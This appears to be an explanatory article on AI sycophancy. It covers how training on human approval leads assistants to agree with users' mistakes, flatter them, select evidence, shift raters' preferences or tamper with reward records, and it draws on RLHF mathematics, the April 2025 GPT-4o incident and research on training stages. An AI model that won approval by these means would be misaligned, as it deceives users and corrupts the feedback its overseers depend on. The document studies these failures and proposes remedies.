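# How AI systems can win approval by changing raters' beliefs and preferences

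## What does it mean to win approval by changing the rater?

Companies train AI assistants partly on human judgement. People compare or score an assistant's answers, and training makes the assistant produce more of what they liked. The method is useful because nobody has a formula for "helpful", and because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. But a rating depends on the rater as well as the answer, so an assistant can win approval by giving better answers or by changing what the rater believes or wants.

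A *rater* is anyone whose judgement is used to train or select a system. *Approval* is the rater's favourable judgement, which depends on what the rater believes and wants at the time. The *intended outcome* is the state of the world the rater or designer was trying to bring about, whether or not anyone can see it.

### How judgements become training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, collect judgements, fit a second model to those judgements, and use that second model to train the assistant.

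To collect judgements, developers usually show a rater one prompt and two answers and ask which is better. From many such choices they fit a *reward model*, a second neural network that predicts what raters will prefer. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a number, *r*(*x*, *y*). In the usual formulation, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states compactly, the chance that a rater prefers the first answer depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

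P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives a value close to 1. In the last step, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model replaces human raters in this step because there are too many answers for people to score.

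None of this measures directly whether an answer is right. The developers behind *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), for instance, describe a reward model that scores how useful a response is "as judged by annotators", and the qualification matters. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in a comparison need not be correct at all; it only has to beat the alternative on the screen. (Developers now also train models on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. That removes the rater's opinion from those tasks but not from the rest.)

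Many raters are paid. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, usually through specialist vendors and under long written instructions, and a contract of about $500,000 is considered small. Users are raters too. ChatGPT sometimes asks users to choose between two answers, and many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Some developers use these clicks only to compare models, while others train on them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write that user feedback appeals to companies because it is free, tracks the satisfaction that their business depends on, and lets the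 model adapt to each person. Another AI model can also stand in for the human rater. It is not publicly known how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

Unlike a paid annotator, a user has a stake in the answer. The user asked the question, and the plan or essay under discussion is often the user's own. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers, since having the same person do both may encourage sycophancy.

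### Three ways to a better mark

Approval can be written as a function of three things:

*A* = *f*(*w*, *b*, *p*)

where *w* is the state of the world, *b* is what the rater believes about it, and *p* is what the rater prefers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the idea a formal basis. In the ordinary mathematics of reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores every action. They replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" of the person, and define that state to include anything that affects the person's evaluation: preferences, beliefs, emotions. The AI system's actions can move the person from one such state to another, after which the same event may get a different score. The function above splits their cognitive state into *b* and *p*.

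Suppose the director of a small charity asks an assistant to report on whether the charity can afford a second warehouse. The assistant's draft has a serious flaw because its five-year budget counts a grant in every year, although the funder has promised it for only one. Without the grant, the warehouse would lose money from the second year on. The director wrongly believes that the grant renews automatically.

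Suppose she marks reports out of ten by the rule *A* = 10 − *p* × *b*, where *b* is the probability she puts on the report containing a serious error and *p* is the number of marks she takes off for such an error. She starts out strict, with *p* = 6. The state of the budget, *w*, affects her mark through *b*, because her belief follows the facts if she checks the table or the assistant tells her what is in it. An assistant that leaves the flaw in and says so plainly gets 10 − 6 = 4. The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare the other things the assistant might do.

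| What the assistant does | Term changed | *b* | *p* | Mark | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the flaw | *w*, and *b* follows | 0 | 6 | 10 | Sound |
| Agrees that the grant renews | *b* | 0 | 6 | 10 | Wrong |
| Leaves the flaw out of the summary | *b* | 0.1 | 6 | 9.4 | Wrong |
| Admits the flaw but praises her | *p*, briefly | 1 | 4 | 6 | Wrong |
| Over months, teaches her to care less about such flaws | *p*, lastingly | 1 | 1 | 9 | Wrong |

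Only the first row gives the charity what it wanted, but fixing the budget earns the same mark as agreeing with the director's mistake. If the reward model has learned her marking faithfully, it gives both reports the same reward, and by the equation above each is equally likely to be preferred. Training against that reward model therefore doesn't favour the sound budget. In practice it may well favour agreement, which takes much less skill than finding the true figures.

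Agreement counts as a change in *b* even though the director already held the false belief, because the right comparison is with what she would have believed had the assistant told her what the funder's letter says. By agreeing, the assistant kept her from learning the truth. The summary does the same without a false sentence. It can give the correct square footage, the correct rent and the total from the budget, but omit what the total assumes.

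Praise fits the scheme less neatly. Telling the director that her brief was unusually perceptive might raise her opinion of the assistant's competence, which is a belief. It might put her in a generous mood, which is neither a belief nor quite a preference, though the table lists it as a brief softening of *p*. Or she might enjoy the compliment and give some of her marks for it, without anything about her having changed.

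In the last row, the assistant benefits only on later reports. Lowering the director's standards gains it nothing on the current report and might even lose it a few marks at first. Whether training rewards this depends on the *horizon*, the number of future steps of reward that the system is trained to take into account.

Some changes to *b* or *p* are legitimate. An assistant that fixes the budget and explains why the total has fallen changes the director's beliefs, as it should. An accountant who persuades her to stop fretting over rounding errors changes her preferences to her benefit. A workable test is whether a fully informed rater would reject the means used to change her beliefs or preferences. Feedback is *gameable* if a system can improve it by means that such a rater would reject. The test is harder to apply to preferences than to beliefs, because a director who no longer cares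 about budget errors may sincerely say she is glad of the change. Much of the paper by Carroll and colleagues is about this difficulty.

Researchers use the word *sycophancy* for several rows of the table. Broadly, it means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, above all by endorsing their views or actions against the evidence. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy. Forty-four studied models that contradict a correct answer to agree with a user's error, while only 16 studied framing, selective evidence or omission that favours the user's side on matters of opinion. Their categories describe what an output does in a conversation, so the slow change in the last row doesn't clearly fit any of them.

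With all of these methods, the director still gives her own honest mark. A system with access to the file where the marks are stored could instead change the 4 to a 10. The record would then be false, because her approval would still be 4. This is called tampering with the recorded reward, and it needs a different remedy, since better security on the file would stop the edit but would not stop a system from talking the director into awarding the 10 herself.

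### Incentive, behaviour and motivation

"AI systems manipulate people for approval" can mean at least three things, which need different evidence.

It can mean that an *incentive* exists. In the warehouse case, the system has an incentive to agree with the director because agreement earns a mark of 10 and candour earns 4. This incentive depends only on the marks, so it would exist even if nobody ever trained a model on them. Williams and colleagues make the strong general claim that a system trained to maximise a reward signal has an incentive to influence the source of that signal by any means available.

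Stuart Russell made an early and influential argument of this type about social media in *Human Compatible* (2019). The algorithms that choose what users see typically aim to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argued that an algorithm does this better by changing what users like than by showing them what they already like, because it is easier to choose items that a more predictable user will click. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. In the terms used above, the click is the approval, and the algorithm raises it by changing *p*.

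The argument depends on three conditions. The training has to count later clicks, because otherwise the algorithm gains nothing by changing a user. Extreme users have to actually be more predictable. And the gain from changing people has to be large enough for the algorithm to find among the much easier gains from matching items to their existing tastes. Russell wrote as though all this had already happened, and named the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. But the reasoning only supports the claim that algorithms would have an incentive to change users, and finding out whether real systems have done so requires measurement.

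That would be a claim about *learned behaviour*, and behaviour does not follow automatically from incentive. A learning algorithm can only reinforce what the model happens to try. Williams and colleagues note that in their own experiments gaming was not a foregone conclusion, even where every simulated user rewarded it. They began with a model whose safety training had left it almost entirely well behaved, and their method relied on random variation in its answers to stumble on anything that scored higher. (It did stumble on it, and quickly.)

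The third claim is about *motivation*, meaning what the system is trying to achieve, if anything. Its best-known statement is in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021). Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no references to go on, only whatever interviews and work trials a child can devise. Some applicants are "saints", who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Some are "sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Others are "schemers", who have plans of their own and want access to the company. All three kinds can do well in the trial, which is all the child sees. Cotra argues that people who train powerful models by watching their behaviour are in the child's position.

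Her sycophant models pursue only human approval. A sycophant financial adviser might put clients' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. It might also hide bad news, or tamper with the cameras and sensors people use to see what is happening. In the warehouse case, that would mean altering the table before the director opens it. People would catch some of this afterwards and give it low ratings. Cotra thought it was unclear whether this correction would produce a saint or a sycophant that is better at hiding what it did.

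She also recorded the main objection, which is that describing models as saints or sycophants is too anthropomorphic. Optimists expect that advanced models may have no long-term goals and will act more like tools or largely out of habit. The objection has some force for present-day sycophancy. Training that rewards a model thousands of times for agreeing with users' stated views could produce a mere habit of endorsing any opinion in a prompt. Such a model would tell the charity director that her grant renews, and it would be sycophantic by any ordinary standard, without representing her approval as a goal.

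Usage of "sycophancy" has moved in this direction. Ye and colleagues observe that early writing on AI safety often kept the dictionary sense, in which a sycophant flatters the powerful out of self-interest. Recent research mostly treats sycophancy as a pattern in outputs and assumes no intent, which experimenters can seldom observe. They also cite Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found that agreement and praise are separable inside language models, so researchers can turn either one up or down without changing the other. This is roughly what one would expect if sycophancy were a collection of habits, but it is weak evidence against a single underlying goal, because two separate habits could serve the same goal.

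A better test is to look for cases where the habit and the goal lead to different behaviour. Suppose the director dislikes yes-men, says so, and marks down any report that merely echoes her. A model with the habit will keep agreeing and lose marks, while a model that pursues approval will start to argue with her, whether or not she is wrong. An *approval-seeking system* is therefore one whose behaviour is best predicted by what will raise approval, whatever happens to the intended outcome. An *outcome-valuing system* is one whose behaviour is best predicted by what will bring about that outcome, even where approval falls. Because both definitions are about predicting behaviour, experiments can provide evidence about which one fits a model without settling what the model wants.

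## Why does training on approval teach models to agree and flatter?

The charity director gave full marks both to a sound budget and to agreement with her mistake. Real raters may give agreement extra credit. A reward model fitted to their choices then learns this bias, and training against the reward model can strengthen it.

### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested whether raters favor answers that agree with the user. It used existing human preference data and fitted a regression to predict which of two answers a rater had chosen from features of each answer. Matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors. Answers that did so were more likely to be chosen even with truthfulness and other qualities held equal. This is a correlation, and agreeing answers might share some attractive quality that the list of features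 missed. The result also doesn't imply that raters dislike the truth.

The researchers then optimised answers against a reward model to test the effect of the bias toward agreement. Optimisation sometimes favoured agreement over truth, but the effect varied across the kinds of sycophancy they measured. One measure, which tracked how far a model's feedback shifts toward what the user wants to hear, rose from about 20% to about 30% during RLHF, so much of that behaviour was present before RLHF began. Developers have since replaced these 2023 models, but the study still matters because it identified a link between ratings and behaviour that later researchers could analyse.

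### How training enlarges a small lean

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of that link. They begin with the usual training objective, in which the assistant earns reward for its answers and pays a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

maximise: average *r*(*x*, *y*) − (1/*β*) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and 1/*β* is the weight of the penalty. A large *β* means a light penalty and strong pressure to score well. The objective has an exact solution:

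P(trained model writes *y*) = P(starting model writes *y*) × *e*^(*β* *r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*

*Z* only makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the director writes that her grant renews every year. The starting model agrees with her 30% of the time and corrects her 70% of the time. The reward model gives 1.0 to agreement and 0.6 to correction, and the penalty weight is 0.2, so *β* = 5. Agreement then gets a weight of 0.3 × *e*⁵ ≈ 44.5, and correction gets 0.7 × *e*³ ≈ 14.1. The trained model therefore agrees about 76% of the time, or 44.5 / (44.5 + 14.1).

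These numbers are invented, but a reward gap of 0.4 does not require badly biased raters. By the logistic formula that links rewards to choices, raters produce that gap if they pick the agreeing answer in about 60% of comparisons. Training turns their 60–40 lean into a model that agrees three times out of four. How far it goes depends on the penalty and on the starting model:

| Starting model agrees | Penalty weight | Trained model agrees |
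|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 | 54% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 76% |
| 30% | 0.1 | 96% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 28% |

If a model already knows the answer and almost never agrees with the mistake, training has few agreeing responses to reinforce. Training multiplies the probability of agreeing, so a probability of zero would stay at zero.

The general result covers any behaviour. Let *g* be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Then

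change in the rate of agreement = Cov(*g*, *e*^(*β* *r*)) / *Z*

where the covariance is over the answers the starting model would write. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average value of *e*^(*β* *r*). When *β* is small, this reduces to comparing average rewards: agreement rises if the reward model scores it higher on average than correction.

When *β* is large, average rewards can be a poor guide to what training will favor, because the exponential gives enormous weight to a few very high scores. Suppose that correcting the director always gets a reward of 0.6, while agreeing gets 0.5 in 99 cases out of 100 and 2.0 in the other, perhaps because the answer is unusually well written. Correction has the higher average reward, and with a penalty weight of 1, training lowers agreement slightly, from 30% to about 29%. With a weight of 0.2, however, training raises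 agreement to about 83%.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to the raters by looking at comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, the only comparisons that affect how the two groups rank. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average across pairs. If the logistic formula describes the raters' choices, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when this average is positive. Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. If it wins 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent, it wins 54% of comparisons overall and the average log-odds is still slightly negative. A few corrections that raters find overwhelmingly better can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

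The derivation assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model flexible enough to fit that data, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions, so the formula is better evidence about the direction of the change than about its size. The result is also weaker when the logistic formula doesn't fit the raters' choices exactly, because their bias then guarantees a gap in the reward only if the bias exceeds a bound set by the fitting error.

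Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken view. For each question, they generated 64 answers with instructions to endorse the mistake and 64 with instructions to correct it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then applied best-of-*N*, a simpler form of optimisation that draws *N* answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As *N* grew, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

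So on most of these questions the reward models scored corrections higher than agreement, and optimizing harder for reward would have made the model more truthful. But the remaining 30–40% is a large minority for questions with known answers. The test is also limited because the answers were produced by instructing a model to agree or correct. The theory is about answers the starting model would write without those instructions, and their scores could be distributed differently.

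Raters may favor answers that agree with the user because supportive answers please them, even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief, so the agreeing answer looks right to them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, which would partly answer Schulman's question about who should label. In the warehouse case, the director would mark "the grant renews" as correct, while an independent rater with the funder's letter would not. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. Thumbs-up data would be the obvious place to look, since users rate answers to their own prompts.

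### A penalty for agreement

The same mathematics suggests a repair. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty *λ* from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief, and choose *λ* just large enough that training leaves the rate of agreement no higher than it was. Where amplification would otherwise occur, the penalty is

*λ* = (1/*β*) × log(*m*₁ / *m*₀)

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average values of *e*^(*β* *r*) for agreeing and correcting answers. In the director's case that is 0.2 × log(*e*⁵ / *e*³) = 0.4. Agreement now earns 0.6, the same as correction, and the trained model agrees 30% of the time, as it did at the start. They prove that among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, this one stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty removes the growth in agreement and disturbs the rest of training as little as possible.

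It also leaves the original 30% in place. A developer who wanted less agreement than that would need a larger penalty, which would further reduce the reward model's accuracy. The penalty also applies only to prompts in which the user believes something false, so someone has to identify those prompts. This is easy when the user is wrong about the capital of France, but for the charity's grant it requires the funder's letter. Anyone who had read that letter could have rewarded the correct budget directly.

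Shapira and colleagues also stress that agreement is hard to recognise. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse a belief through its framing. Any automatic detector will make mistakes, and a model trained against the detector may learn to exploit them. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a similar signal from the reward and got less sycophantic answers under best-of-*N*. Whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one remains untested.

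### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a product is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April 2025 and by Sunday had concluded that the model was behaving badly. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

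In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI reported behaviour worse than flattery, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

In that account, OpenAI also explained how the training had gone wrong. It trains on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new thumbs-up and thumbs-down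 signal probably added to the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases memory, which carries information about a user between conversations, made the sycophancy worse.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they had not been asked to look for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

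The user trial could hardly have caught the problem because it measured thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which are forms of approval or close to it. A model that has learned to please users at the expense of the truth will look like an improvement on these measures. The experts were useful because they applied a different standard.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good, and offer an optional early testing phase. In its shorter account, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with answers that please users at first but disappoint them later. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a system rewarded for it could also gain by changing what users want.

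The episode fits the mechanism well but does not prove it. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish a comparison with a model retrained without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the shift in the model's behavior that data caused.

### How much of the blame belongs to RLHF

Shapira and colleagues state that optimisation amplifies an existing bias rather than creating one. In their formula, training can make a response more common only if the starting model already produced it sometimes. This raises the question of how sycophantic models are before they are trained on approval.

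In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) reported that large models very often agreed with users even without RLHF. They described a user who held a view on a question, gave models the question with two possible answers, and counted how often the models chose the user's side. The score was similar after any number of RLHF steps, including zero, and a thousand steps changed it by less than 5%. Perez and colleagues suggested that models pick up the habit from internet text, where people often talk to others who share their views. Readers later wondered whether the zero-step model had already been tuned to imitate a polite assistant, as Anthropic, the company that built it, had done with other models before RLHF. Perez replied that it had not.

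OpenAI's *base models*, which are trained only to predict text, gave different results. In *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2023) tested them on one of the same sets of questions. The base model davinci sided with the user 53.7% of the time, where chance is 50%, and this rose only to 56.7% when the prompt was changed to match the original study. Size made no difference. Two of OpenAI's later models, which had further training, were clearly sycophantic. Wei and colleagues (2023), however, found sycophancy in Google's larger base models and more of it after instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. Nobody has fully explained why the companies' base models differed.

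Part of the dispute comes from using one name for different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested two of them separately, using multiple-choice questions and 13 versions of openly available models, from base models to finished assistants. In one set-up, the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B". In the other, the user objected after the model had answered.

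They also measured how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a model prefers C to B by 3 units of log-odds (odds of about 20 to 1), and the user's claim moves it 2 units toward B. It still answers C. A second model with a lead of 1 unit, moved by the same amount, switches to B. Counting changed answers would make the first model look more independent, although the user influenced both equally. Training after the base stage made models' leads two to twenty times larger, so finished assistants changed their answers less often than their base models did in response to a claim in the prompt, even though they had not become less open to influence.

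After accounting for firmness, Yao and colleagues found that every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger with a record of being wrong. Later training mostly preserved that ranking and strengthened it in several model families. Some of this deference is reasonable, since a professor's opinion is evidence. But a surprising share of the effect isn't deference, since merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

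When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. Finished assistants dropped more than half of the correct answers in which they had low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those in which they had the most confidence. When the user suggested a different answer instead, assistants switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Several switched as often when their confidence was high as when it was low, so they were hardly weighing the user's remark against their own knowledge.

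Training on approval does not always make models more willing to give way. Yao and colleagues tracked models through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, then preference optimisation, in which it learns from comparisons. In Tülu 3, an openly documented model family, willingness to give way peaked after imitation, and learning from preferences reduced it. In OLMo 2, another such family, it grew at every stage. Imitation can still pass on the effects of approval training indirectly. OpenAI says its example answers come from humans or from existing models, and an existing model that earlier raters rewarded for giving way will write examples that give way.

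Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, disagree with Yao and colleagues about the base models. They tested 741 saved versions from 30 model lineages, each running from early training to a released model. In the test, a user describes something they did, such as baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and asks whether it was wrong. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict. The user then disagrees or, for comparison, makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

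In most lineages, models already gave way to opposing opinions before post-training. In OLMo 3, the extra chance that an opposing opinion would overturn the model's verdict rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when developers added instruction-style material late in pretraining. In Apertus, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. Post-training raised this extra chance in some models and lowered it in others, with a median change of only 0.11 between the base and finished models.

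These results probably differ from those of Yao and colleagues, who challenged answers that the model had chosen itself and got right, because the verdict here was planted. A model may abandon a verdict more readily when somebody else wrote it. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. The OLMo 3 result also shows that the meaning of "base model" has become less clear, since developers now mix assistant-style dialogue into pretraining.

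Huang and Cai found a clearer role for preference training when they looked at individual questions. Two models can give way to pressure equally often but on different questions. They tried to predict which questions the finished Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters would give way on, beyond what its behaviour without pressure already revealed. Using the same model's preference-trained stage as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a related model, built from the same base by another route, removed 19%. Later training may therefore affect which questions a model gives way on more than how often it gives way.

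RLHF can therefore add to sycophancy, even if a base model already scores high on one test, but it doesn't cause all of it. Pretraining supplies answers that side with the user, supervised examples can make them more common, and preference training amplifies or reduces them depending on what the reward favours. The evidence from stage-by-stage comparisons comes mainly from open models of modest size. In the main experiments of Yao and colleagues, the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

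### Flattery, and how sycophantic current models are

*Flattery* is unearned praise of the person or their work. It can occur without agreement, as when the assistant admitted the flaw in the budget but praised the director. The covariance formula still applies if *g* marks unearned praise instead of agreement, so such praise will increase if answers containing it tend to have higher rewards. But a penalty that detects only agreement would not apply to praise given without it.

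A model's tone and its tendency to agree can influence each other in training. Ye and colleagues describe work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who trained models to be warmer and more empathetic and found that they became substantially more sycophantic. A developer who adjusts only an assistant's tone may therefore also change how readily it agrees.

Benchmarks measure different kinds of sycophancy, and their rankings can conflict. SycEval tests whether a model gives up a factual answer when the user disputes it. ELEPHANT compares a model's answers to open-ended requests for advice with people's answers, looking for excessive validation, indirectness, acceptance of the user's framing and endorsement of the user's conduct. According to Ye and colleagues, SycEval ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT ranked it as the least. Both rankings could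 be right, since a model might give up factual answers easily and still be blunt about how a user treated a friend.

Company reports and outside tests can disagree for the same reason. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released in August 2025, included changes to reduce sycophancy, but it remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks) lists sycophancy among the subjects of its alignment assessment. Such entries are hard to compare across companies. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and found no common protocol that covers several dimensions of safety and that developers apply consistently to leading models.

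Yao and colleagues, and Huang and Cai, published rates in 2026, but both measured open models, so this gap remains for the largest commercial systems. Even within one method, a single rate is hard to interpret without knowing the wording used. Yao and colleagues report that in earlier studies, chat models dropped correct answers on 10% to 80% of questions after a challenge, depending on the model and the phrasing.

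A better benchmark would also need a standard for how much agreement is too much. Ye and colleagues cite a proposal by Atwell and colleagues (2025) to count only the part of a model's shift toward the user that exceeds the shift a rational reasoner would make on the same evidence. This suits matters of opinion, which have no answer key, though people can dispute what a rational reasoner would conclude. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts split over softened criticism and a deferential tone. They agreed much more about a model that favours the user's position through selective framing, even if it never openly endorses that position.

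## How can true but selected evidence win undeserved approval?

In the warehouse example, the assistant's summary misled the director without a false sentence. The assistant used *selective evidence*, which is true information that a system picks for its effect on the rater's judgement while leaving out the rest. Checking each sentence for errors won't reveal the selection.

A well-known result in economics shows that selecting evidence can sway even a rater who knows exactly how the other side chooses it and who reasons about it perfectly.

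### Persuading a rater who knows the rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants correct verdicts. We can apply its numbers to an assistant and a rater. Suppose the rater knows that 30% of the assistant's work is correct but can't inspect the work herself. She approves a piece whenever she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be correct. With no further information, she gives every piece a 30% chance of being correct and approves nothing. If the assistant reveals which pieces are correct, in a way she can trust, she approves exactly those, so its approval rate is 30%.

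The assistant can double that rate by being less informative. Say it runs a test that all correct work passes and that 3/7 of incorrect work also passes, and it reports every result honestly. For the charity's budget, the test might be whether the columns add up. They always do in a sound budget, and they often do in a budget that counts a grant the charity won't receive. The rater knows how lenient the test is. Then

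P(pass) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

P(correct, given a pass) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

Out of 100 pieces, all 30 correct ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 incorrect ones. A pass leaves the rater 50% sure that the piece is correct, which is the minimum she needs to approve it, so she approves all 60. No test can win more approval, because if any more incorrect pieces passed, a pass would leave her below 50% and she would approve nothing. The model assumes that she approves work when she is exactly 50% sure. If she didn't, a slightly stricter test would win almost as much approval.

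A rater who reasons perfectly and knows that 70% of the work is wrong can still approve 60% of it, because the laws of probability only require her beliefs to be right on average. She gives the 60 passing pieces a 50% chance of being right and the 40 failing pieces no chance, which averages to the true rate of 30% (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). The assistant gains by spreading her doubt unevenly. She is certain that the failing pieces are wrong, but she would have rejected them anyway, so the assistant loses nothing. The test doesn't make the rater more accurate overall. If she had rejected everything, she would have judged 70 of the 100 pieces correctly. With the test, she rightly approves 30 and rightly rejects 40, which also makes 70.

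The size of the gain depends on how the rater turns beliefs into approval. In this set-up, the highest possible approval rate is the rater's starting belief divided by the confidence she requires, so a rater who required 90% confidence would approve at most 0.3 / 0.9, or 33%, of the time. The charity director from the warehouse example gives marks that fall in direct proportion to her belief that the report contains an error. If she knew the assistant's reporting rule, no choice of test could change her average mark. With a thumbs-up button, the choice of test can change the average approval rate because the button turns a gradual belief into a yes or a no.

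The result also depends on what economists call commitment. The assistant chooses its test in advance, the rater sees which test it chose, and the assistant can't misreport the result. Without these restrictions, the assistant would gain by reporting a pass for work that had failed. The rater would know this, so she would learn nothing from a reported pass and would go back to approving nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that the assumption is reasonable in some real settings. For example, American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to consider it. They also prove that a sender who can't commit never does better against a rational receiver than one who can.

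A trained assistant meets part of the requirement, because once training ends, its weights fix how it tends to report in every conversation. But raters don't see the rule those weights encode, and the 60% limit holds only for raters who understand how the evidence reached them. A rater who takes a pass as proof that the work is good will approve anything that passes, so the assistant does best by using a test that all work passes, which wins 100% approval.

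### Selected facts over a long conversation

In the example above, the rater receives one report on each piece of work. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a conversation in which evidence arrives bit by bit and the user's opinion influences what she sees next. Its aim is to explain how people can become certain of outlandish beliefs after long exchanges with a chatbot.

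The conversation concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and the user begins by giving each answer a 50% chance. Every round then has four steps:

1. The user states a view. She picks each answer with the probability she currently gives it, so a user who is 70% sure of something asserts it 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.
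3. The bot reports one fact.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

An impartial bot reports one of its two facts at random. A sycophantic bot reports whatever will most strengthen the view the user has just stated, and in the basic version of the model it may invent a fact. Chandra and colleagues also studied a "factual" sycophant, which may choose between the two facts but must report a true one. Both kinds of sycophant are designed only to validate what the user said in the current round, regardless of what she ends up believing.

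Suppose the user has stated the false view. Each fact has a 2/5 chance of supporting her view, so the impartial bot reports a confirming fact 40% of the time. The factual sycophant reports a confirming fact unless both facts point to the truth, which happens with probability (3/5)² = 36%, so it reports one 64% of the time. If her view is true, the impartial bot reports a confirming fact 60% of the time and the sycophant does so 1 − (2/5)² = 84% of the time.

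| Bot | Confirms a false view | Confirms a true view | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Always selects, true facts only | 64% | 84% | 1.31 |
| Always confirms, inventing if necessary | 100% | 100% | 1 |

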